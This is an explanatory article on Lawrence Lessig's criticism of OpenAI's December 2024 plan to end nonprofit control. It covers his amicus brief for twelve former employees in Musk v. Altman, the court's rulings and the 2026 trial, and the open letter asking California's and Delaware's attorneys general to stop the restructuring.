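# Lawrence Lessig's criticism of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control

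## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and how Lessig entered the dispute, 2015–2024

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. When it took on investors in 2019, it left the charity's board in charge of the business, and in December 2024 it proposed to end that arrangement. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, opposed the proposal. In April 2025, Fortune reported, he represented twelve former employees who asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and less than two weeks later he signed an open letter against the plan. His involvement had begun a year earlier, over former employees' freedom to criticise the company. He had already represented Frances Haugen, the whistleblower who leaked internal documents from Facebook.

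### The charity and its business

A charity has no owners, and its assets must serve the charitable purpose written into its founding documents. The charity at the top of the OpenAI group is a nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc., and the wording of its purpose has changed over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes a certificate of incorporation under which the nonprofit would fund research, development and distribution of AI technology and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, quotes the newer wording in an article for ProMarket. In that version, the purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the nonprofit will seek to "distribute" the technology, with no mention of open source. Artificial general intelligence,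 or AGI, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Donations paid for OpenAI's early research. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts, including $50 million or more each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. By 2019 the company estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. No donor would give that much, so OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors while the nonprofit kept control.

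Nonprofit control here means the legal power to direct OpenAI's for-profit arm. The OpenAI nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, which governed the for-profit arm. Investors and employees could therefore hold large financial stakes without gaining any say over what the company built or when it released it.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the governing agreement of the for-profit arm, at first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company, required it to put the charity's tax-exempt purposes ahead of "maximizing profits for the other participants". This also helped the nonprofit keep its tax exemption. Agreements with investors advised them to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Chan Loui adds that the for-profit arm could put all of its cash back into research and never pay them anything. The nonprofit also committed to a board with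 an independent majority, but "independent" meant only that a director held no equity in the for-profit arm, so a director with other commercial ties to the company could still have qualified.

OpenAI also capped each investor's return at a fixed multiple of the investment, reportedly up to 100 times, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. At a cap of 100 times, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. If the investment's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $500 million.

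A cap that high might never have taken effect. Chan Loui cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted over $20 billion under this structure. If the hundredfold limit had applied to all of it, investors could have taken out $2 trillion before the nonprofit received the full benefit of the cap, or less if some had agreed to a smaller multiple. OpenAI set stricter terms for AGI, promising that commercial licences to it would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not the investors.

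In November 2023, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the firing were gone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes this as a sign that OpenAI had guarded itself against shareholders but not against "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers whom the company cannot do without and whose own stakes give them a reason to want profit. The episode is strong evidence against treating nonprofit control as a sufficient safeguard. It doesn't settle whether the control was worth keeping, because a board that loses such a dispute still has the legal power to challenge management again.

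### Whom the directors answer to

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those the organisation serves. In an ordinary company those are the shareholders, who can enforce the duty with votes and lawsuits. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

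Suppose a company has a new model that would earn a lot of money but that its directors suspect is unsafe. Directors of an ordinary company would ask how releasing it would affect the value of the shares, including through lawsuits and lost reputation. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh the earnings against the danger, and could lawfully decide either way. Directors of a charity whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity would have to ask whether the release served that purpose, and could consider the earnings only to the extent that they helped fund that purpose.

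Enforcement also differs. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule to how a PBC strikes this balance, so they do not second-guess a decision made with care and without a conflict of interest. People the company harms have no right to sue over the balance, and the courts' deference gives stockholders, who can sue, little chance of winning. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, since the same rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who choose to consider the public. Chan Loui says a typical Delaware PBC is accountable only to its own board for how, or whether, it serves the public good.

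OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, contains the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites this line alongside similar statements from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Typically, only a charity's directors and the state's attorney general, who acts on the public's behalf, can go to court over a breach of duty. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the OpenAI nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it does business and holds its assets, both have authority over it.

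A charity that wants to use its existing assets for a new purpose needs a court's permission, and the attorney general joins the case as a necessary party. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court may allow the change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must also be reasonably close to the original one.

### The December 2024 plan

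OpenAI published its restructuring proposal on 27 December 2024. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would no longer be in charge of the company. The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value determined by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI expected it to be "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

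The main reason OpenAI gave for restructuring was the need to raise more money. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also said that the existing structure, as it had been designed to do, kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the mission. It added that the nonprofit could not easily do anything beyond controlling the business.

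Investors did demand that OpenAI restructure. In April 2025 it raised $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, on terms that might oblige it to return $20 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year. It is less clear whether the mission needed their money. Chan Loui reports that AI experts who fear the technology's risks say the nonprofit could pursue AGI more slowly with less capital, and that its purpose was never to get there first.

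Much depended on whether the plan changed the nonprofit's purpose or only its activities. As Chan Loui understands it, OpenAI's position was that a nonprofit spending its share of the profits on good works would still be benefiting humanity. She finds this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for this one, whose main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI. However, the passages she quotes from the certificate do not mention control of a subsidiary, and they expressly permit funding research and supporting "educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives", which gives OpenAI's reading some support. The support for her reading comes from what the nonprofit did after 2019 and what it had promised investors and staff. A related argument, that the directors would breach their duty by giving up control, became prominent in the open letter of April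 2025.

### Lessig's clients and his statements in 2024

Lessig's involvement began in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher OpenAI had hired to forecast the future of AI, had refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the episode. Kokotajlo later said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that Lessig had offered his services for free, and that he had passed Lessig's name on to others who felt the same way. When Gazetteer SF interviewed Lessig in mid-June, he had 15 clients, all former employees.

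Lessig's interview with Gazetteer SF is mostly about employment law. He argued that vested options count as wages in California and that an employer cannot withhold wages to extract a promise of silence. He said he was looking at "every legal option", including a lawsuit and new legislation, to secure his clients' freedom to speak about risks that were "not being appropriately dealt with". He did not say why OpenAI might be neglecting those risks.

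On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. Lessig represented some of the signers but did not sign the letter himself. The signers wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The *New York Times*, quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, reported their complaint that OpenAI, once a nonprofit laboratory, was prioritizing profits and growth.

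Lessig backed the letter in an opinion piece for CNN. According to a summary written at the time by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI #8*, Lessig argued that the law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but that this is little help when unsafe conduct is legal, so OpenAI and its competitors should adopt the letter's principles. One of those principles is an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns with regulators, an independent body or the company's board. This is about as close as Lessig came to discussing OpenAI's board in 2024, and the summary does not mention the nonprofit's control of the business. Later that month he discussed the same proposal with the legal publication Lawfare. The published description of that discussion, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), lists as topics his work for the signers, the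 need for a right to warn and its possible scope.

His views on self-regulation are much clearer. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety protocols and follow them. It would also have provided for outside auditors and protected whistleblowers. Lessig wrote that companies claimed to have such protocols already, but whistleblowers had shown that some did not follow their own, and that the opposition to the bill was designed to keep safety "optional". He attributed the lobbying to the power of money in American politics and was not surprised that companies wanted to avoid regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

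In November 2024 Lessig told Bloomberg Tax that it was naive to think AI companies could police themselves (*AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats*). Where there was a risk, he said, "they're not going to take care of it". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had voided its non-disparagement terms in May.

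Lessig does not discuss the OpenAI nonprofit, its directors' duties or the profit cap in any of these articles and interviews. This is partly a matter of timing, since the company published its plan four days before the end of 2024. But the idea was already in dispute by then. The News International reported that Musk had sued in August and that Meta had urged California's attorney general to block the conversion. Lessig's clients did address corporate structure that year, writing with their fellow signers in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. Ten months later, Lessig went to court for former employees who wanted to preserve one of those structures. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a safeguard is inadequate and still oppose removing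 it.

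## The court brief for twelve former employees, April 2025

Lessig's clients asked to be heard in *Musk v. Altman*, which was mainly a donor's complaint. Musk had founded OpenAI with Altman, Greg Brockman and others and left in 2018. He filed his federal complaint in August 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he alleged that Altman and Brockman had drawn millions of dollars from him by promising an organisation that would put people ahead of profit, and had then started building "a for-profit behemoth". By November the complaint had grown to 26 claims, some under antitrust law. Microsoft was among the defendants, and Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined him as a plaintiff.

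Musk also asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from going further with its conversion during the case. To get one, he had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win. That depended on whether his donations, which Fortune (2025) put at around $45 million, had created a charitable trust. Under such a trust, the recipient is bound to use a gift only for the agreed charitable purpose. The judge refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", and that she pointed to signs that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

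The refusal was not much of a victory for OpenAI, because Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do probably justified a faster trial. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in the plan but that she needed more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported that on 4 April she scheduled the trial for 16 March 2026. Lessig filed the former employees' brief a week after she set the date.

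### What the former employees told the court

On 11 April Lessig asked for permission to submit an amicus brief, a filing that offers a court information or arguments from people who are not parties to the case. His clients were Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and eleven others: Jacob Hilton, Todor Markov, William Saunders, Steven Adler, Jeffrey Wu, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Carroll Wainwright, Rosemary Campbell, Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had held jobs in policy, safety or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The twelve told the court that they had an interest in the case because it concerned a mission and a structure "that they helped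 shape".

The former employees opposed OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Their central claim was that if the nonprofit agreed to a change that took away its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission". Ghaffary and Nayak quote this line from the filing in *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*. The claim concerns the nonprofit's duty to its charitable purpose, so it could be true even if OpenAI had promised Musk nothing.

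Lessig made these arguments as counsel. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* attributes to him the statement that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". He presumably agreed with it, but a lawyer's brief argues the clients' case. He declined to comment when Bloomberg asked him about the filing.

Much of the evidence was about what OpenAI had told its own staff. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reports that the twelve said executives had repeatedly stressed that the nonprofit's oversight mattered to the company's ability to carry out its mission. They also cited public statements. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* mentions Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he described the nonprofit's control and the cap on profits and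 said that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

The former employees said the structure also helped OpenAI recruit, above all people worried about AI safety. They said some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's development of AI ethical. If that is right, the promise of nonprofit oversight was valuable to OpenAI because it attracted staff whom its rivals also wanted.

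The former employees' evidence bears on a gap in the legal argument, which is that the certificate of incorporation apparently contains nothing about control of a subsidiary. If executives themselves repeatedly treated control as part of the mission, that helps to fill the gap. But disappointed employees don't acquire a right to dictate a charity's structure, and these twelve are a poor sample of the whole workforce, because most came from safety and policy work and they would have cared most about the nonprofit.

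The former employees' most concrete argument concerned OpenAI's Charter, which promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The twelve argued that OpenAI could no longer credibly commit to this after the restructuring. If a careful rival were a year from AGI and OpenAI were two years away, keeping the promise would mean giving up the race and most of what investors had paid for. The directors of a charity or a public benefit corporation could lawfully order this, but the corporation's directors would answer to shareholders who stood to lose a great deal. The former employees wrote that those shareholders would have reason to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

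This argument seems right about incentives, although it assumes the promise was credible to begin with. No outsider could force OpenAI to keep it, and the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 suggests that employees and Microsoft might have resisted an order to stand down, whatever the nonprofit's legal powers. The restructuring would have weakened an already doubtful promise.

### Markov's declaration

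The brief came with a three-page declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about the non-disparagement agreements, on which Lessig had begun advising former staff in 2024. The Decoder reported that Altman had at first denied knowing about the agreements, but that documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about this, he was probably also insincere about the Charter, which Markov had come to see as "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people.

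The declaration is only indirect evidence about the restructuring. It bears on whether Altman's assurances deserve trust, and a court might give little weight to an inference from one alleged lie to a general insincerity about the Charter. It is also in tension with the rest of the brief. Markov wrote that the Charter had provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth, while he and the other eleven were asking the judge to consider what would be lost if the Charter's promises became unenforceable. The two views are compatible, because the Charter is a published statement and nonprofit control is a legal power that a board can use. Someone who has stopped believing in the statement has more reason to want to keep the power. Still, the declaration gave OpenAI's critics a stronger case against Altman than for nonprofit control.

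Markov had interests on both sides. By April 2025 he was a researcher at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and would presumably gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't weigh one interest against the other, though people rarely make a sworn statement that endangers their own savings just to help an employer.

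He also distanced the filing from Musk, writing on X that it had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and was about the public interest. The distinction mattered because Musk's motives were open to question. He owned a rival, xAI, which was itself a public benefit corporation, and in February he had led a $97.4 billion bid to buy OpenAI. Two days before the brief, OpenAI had countersued him over what it described as a relentless campaign to damage the company.

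The brief still supported Musk's side in court, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was quick to use it. He told Bloomberg that it "confirms what we already knew", and that Altman had used the charitable mission as a prop to exploit both Musk and "top AI talent". The former employees had a narrower aim than Musk. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, and a settlement that ensured this and paid Musk nothing would have met their objection.

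### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. In a statement to several outlets, it said "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same." It added that the for-profit arm was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same structure as xAI and as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

None of this answers the former employees' objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. OpenAI agreed that it would lose control, arguing, according to Reuters, that it needed to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds. The comparison with rivals shows that the corporate form is respectable and common among AI companies, but not that a charity may give up control of its main asset to adopt it. Recruits who had turned down Anthropic for the sake of nonprofit oversight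 evidently thought nonprofit control made a difference. The remark about where the signatories worked is a fair warning about their motives, but it doesn't affect whether they were correct.

OpenAI had a better answer in its broader case for the plan. It argued that the nonprofit would give up control but hold a stake that would grow with the company and pay for charitable work. Here OpenAI at least accepted that the nonprofit would lose control, and defended what it would get in return. Whether that exchange was lawful depends on what the charitable purpose was, which the former employees wanted the judge to consider.

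### Why the judge turned the brief away

On 1 May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied leave to file the brief. In a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she wrote that the proposed brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

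The reason was the stage the case had reached. OpenAI and Microsoft had moved to dismiss Musk's claims, and on such a motion a judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The former employees' recollections of what executives had told them could not affect that decision. At the injunction stage, when she had to weigh evidence and the public interest, the same judge had accepted amicus briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, a youth-led AI safety campaign group, as a reader noted in a comment on Wiblin and Chan Loui's interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* (2025). A brief like the former employees' might have had a better chance at that stage.

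The footnote settled little beyond denying the former employees the chance to give Gonzalez Rogers their account in their own words, without waiting for a party to ask for it. She left Musk free to call any of them as witnesses. She did not find that they were wrong about what OpenAI had promised, or that the nonprofit could lawfully give up control.

Another part of the same order did more damage to their argument. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former member of the nonprofit, had sued on the nonprofit's behalf, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached their fiduciary duty to it. This was probably the claim in the case closest to the twelve's argument, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because Musk and Zilis lacked standing, meaning the legal right to bring it. Musk's claims of fraud, implied contract and breach of charitable trust survived, but they depended largely on what Altman and Brockman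 had promised him in return for his donations, and much less on what the nonprofit's board owed the public.

That left the former employees' question mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the interview, recorded two days after the March order, Chan Loui said she suspected the judge had written the order partly as a signal to the attorneys general. She added that if they stayed silent without good reason, the court could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public.

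### The 2026 trial

In the May 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers also addressed an early version of the argument that later ended the case. OpenAI had said that the fraud claim was too late under a three-year time limit, because Altman had emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity in 2019. She answered that the email concerned an entity other than the nonprofit, and that she could not decide the point on the record she had.

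The trial opened in Oakland in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the December 2024 plan and completed its restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 30 April Musk acknowledged under questioning that no contract had set the terms of his donations. He told the court, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and said he had relied on his understanding of the founding mission and on the corporate charter.

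On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

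Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose. The finding on timing doesn't answer the former employees' question either, because it concerned how long Musk had waited to sue over his own grievance. The former employees were objecting to a plan that OpenAI published more than four months after he filed his federal complaint. Before the judge ruled on the brief, Lessig also signed a letter to the two officials whose standing was not in doubt.

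## The letter asking two attorneys general to stop the plan, April 2025

On 17 April 2025, six days after Lessig filed the former employees' brief, more than 30 people sent a 25-page letter to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They published it on 23 April as *Not for Private Gain* (2025). They asked the two officials to stop the December 2024 plan and keep the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI.

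Lessig was one of several law professors who signed the letter, including Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Katharina Pistor of Columbia. He does not seem to have drafted it. *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, in the newsletter Obsolete, named three main authors: Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It also quoted supplementary statements by four signers, but none by Lessig. His signature is still better evidence of his own opinion than the brief, which he filed for clients.

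The other signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, all Nobel laureates. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) reported that five of the twelve former employees from the brief also signed. The letter gave OpenAI's critics a way to act without Musk. Bonta's office had just refused to let Musk sue in California's name, noting his apparent personal and financial interest. In a supplementary statement quoted by Obsolete, Hinton wrote that he was happy there was an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

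The signers argued that the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that its directors have a legal duty to advance that purpose. In their view, controlling a leading AI company advances it better than any sum of money could, so giving up control would breach the directors' duty, and the attorneys general should prevent it.

### What the charity is for

The signers wrote that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." The certificate of incorporation says OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rules out "the private gain of any person". The signers quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it. The Charter says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this.

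OpenAI can point to another line in the Charter, which says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over AGI's effects. The company's lawyers relied on that line in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a 15 May letter to Bonta that answered a different group of critics. They described the mission in one place as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and in another as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". A company that falls behind is failing at a mission to develop AGI, but it might fulfil a mission to ensure that AGI goes well by slowing down or by helping a more careful rival. The certificate's wording favours the signers here, although it lists conducting AI research as one way of pursuing the purpose.

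### The directors' duty and *Oberly v. Kirby*

The signers based the directors' duty on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion by Justice Walsh about a family foundation. Fred M. Kirby set up the foundation in 1931. By 1985 his grandson, also called Fred, was running it, and about 80% of its assets were shares in Alleghany, a company he chaired. Tax law required the foundation to dispose of most of those shares, so it swapped them with Alleghany for American Express shares at market prices. The four directors who approved the swap, Fred and his three siblings, all held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

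Fred and his immediate family later removed the siblings from the board, and the siblings sued. Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries and argued that the swap had been unfair to the foundation.

The court decided that corporate law, not the stricter law of trusts, governs a charitable corporation. Judges therefore can't second-guess "facially valid decisions" by its directors. But because a charity has a limited purpose, its directors have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and protect its assets. If they do something that is "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, they act ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. Walsh added in a footnote that such a threat would make a deal invalid even if directors with no personal stake had approved it.

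Oberly lost the case. The court found that the foundation had got a better price from Alleghany than it could have got elsewhere. The swap also left the foundation's work unchanged, because that work was holding investments and giving away the profits.

The case supports the signers' claim that the duty exists, but it is less clear whether it supports their claim that the plan breaches it. For the Kirby foundation, one block of shares was about as good as another. The signers would say that control of OpenAI is different because it is how the nonprofit pursues its purpose. If a court agreed, giving up control would look much like the threat Walsh described. Otherwise, the court might treat the plan as a debatable decision for the directors to make.

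Under Walsh's opinion, directors with a conflict of interest must show that a deal was entirely fair, but if independent directors approve it, the burden of proof falls on the attorney general. So the signers had a legal reason to ask which directors were taking part in the decision and whether any would receive equity. Obsolete had reported in *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* that at least seven of the nonprofit's ten directors, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

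OpenAI could use another part of the opinion against the signers. Fred's siblings had relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that the family would go on managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight, because he could have written that wish into the certificate and had not. OpenAI could say the same about the many remarks the signers quoted in which Altman and Brockman praised nonprofit control. The signers would answer that they quoted those remarks to show what serves the purpose already in OpenAI's certificate, and that a court may consult them if the certificate's wording is ambiguous.

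In a footnote to *Not for Private Gain*, the signers added that they were not claiming it was impossible in principle for a commercial company to build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to drop the structure under the kind of pressure it was meant to withstand. This keeps the argument from being a case against every AI company, but it also makes the threat harder to prove. The signers could not assume that a commercial OpenAI would harm the public, so they had to show that losing specific safeguards made harm more likely.

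### The Manhattan Project example

The signers argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity whose mission is to ensure that nuclear technology is safe and benefits humanity. In 1943 the charity controls the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and it sells that control to a company and spends the money on other good causes. However much good the money did, the charity would have given up its best chance to influence how the technology was developed. A former OpenAI employee had already given the newsletter Obsolete nearly the same example. Michael Dorff of UCLA, who signed the letter, told Obsolete that he could not see "any amount of money" that would serve the mission better.

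The signers argued that a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if a nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars could do a great deal for health, education and science. They said a health programme, however valuable, is not OpenAI's purpose. They cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey, in which the court doubted that even a premium for control would make up for losing it.

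They also argued that the nonprofit might get nothing for its control. The plan would swap its existing economic interest in the business for shares. If that interest was worth $30 billion and the nonprofit received $30 billion in shares, it would be no richer and would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit could already make grants, and had given away about $10 million in its 2020 financial year. This seems to me the most damaging point in the letter, because it holds even if control has a price.

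The claim that no price could be enough is harder to defend. Obsolete's reporter, otherwise sympathetic, suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might be an exception if it lobbied for binding safeguards on all advanced AI. OpenAI is only one company, and if it slowed down for safety, others could overtake it. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, so whoever controlled it controlled much more of the technology than OpenAI's nonprofit does.

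Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz had sketched a similar compromise in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). They thought the plan would probably fail the legal test for changing a charity's purpose. But they accepted that the nonprofit could stop being the parent company if it received fair value, including for its loss of control, had an independent board, and spent its time monitoring AI companies. The letter's signers agreed that money could in principle buy influence over AGI, but they thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They may well have been right, and the December 2024 plan did not propose to spend the money on AGI anyway.

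### The six safeguards

The signers listed six safeguards that the existing structure provided and said what they expected to happen to each under the plan.

| Safeguard | Under the December 2024 plan | The signers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Lost | The PBC's directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Lost | The PBC's directors would owe the public no enforceable duty |
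| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Reportedly lost | News reports said recent investments depended on removing the caps |
| A commitment to a majority-independent board | Unknown | OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would make one |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default | The PBC and its investors would presumably own it |
| The Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and assist it | Unknown | OpenAI had not repeated the promise, and the PBC could easily drop it |

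Only the first two losses followed directly from the published plan. The other four depended on terms OpenAI had not disclosed, so it was unclear whether they would happen. The first two still mattered most, because a board with no enforceable duty to the public could later abandon any of the other four protections.

The nonprofit's ownership of AGI could be the most important safeguard if OpenAI succeeds in building it. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI. The signers pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore subsidise access to AGI or even transfer control of it to a government body. A company with ordinary shareholders would find it very hard to justify either. *Not for Private Gain* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing removing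 the restriction on Microsoft.

The signers also warned Bonta and Jennings that the plan would weaken their authority over OpenAI. An attorney general can oversee decisions about OpenAI's models only because a charity is responsible for them. If the PBC took over those decisions, the officials would still supervise the nonprofit's grants and shareholding, but they could no longer use charity law to challenge the release of a dangerous model. Only shareholders could then sue over how the PBC balanced competing interests, and most of them would want more profit. The argument is sound, though neither office had visibly used this power to influence how OpenAI developed its models.

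### Capital, staff and China

OpenAI's main defence was that it had to compete. In a court filing that the signers quoted, it said every significant rival could offer conventional equity to investors and staff. In their letter of 15 May, the lawyers wrote that GPT-3 (2020) had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018), and that for 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI also said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure. It argued that if it could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. This is a serious argument, because control of a company that has fallen far behind is worth little to a charity.

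The signers replied that the structure was supposed to have competitive disadvantages. They said the board could already consider the interests of investors and employees when this served the nonprofit's purpose, but could not put those interests ahead of that purpose. They added that investors' complaints about an unfamiliar capital structure seemed to be about the profit caps, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying the caps required ending nonprofit control.

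Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, went further. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), he argued that nonprofit control limits profit only when the profitable course is bad for humanity, so investors who want to remove it must have such a course in mind. But investors had watched the board fire Altman in November 2023, and they could have wanted a more predictable company without planning anything harmful. The signers' narrower point did turn out to be right, because by 15 May OpenAI was using the same argument about capital to defend a revised plan that left the nonprofit in control.

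The appeal to competition also assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI first. The signers doubted this. They cited reports that the company had cut back its safety testing, failed to give its safety team a promised 20% of its computing power, and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. They wrote that OpenAI differed from its competitors in its duty to put humanity first, and that the plan would remove that duty.

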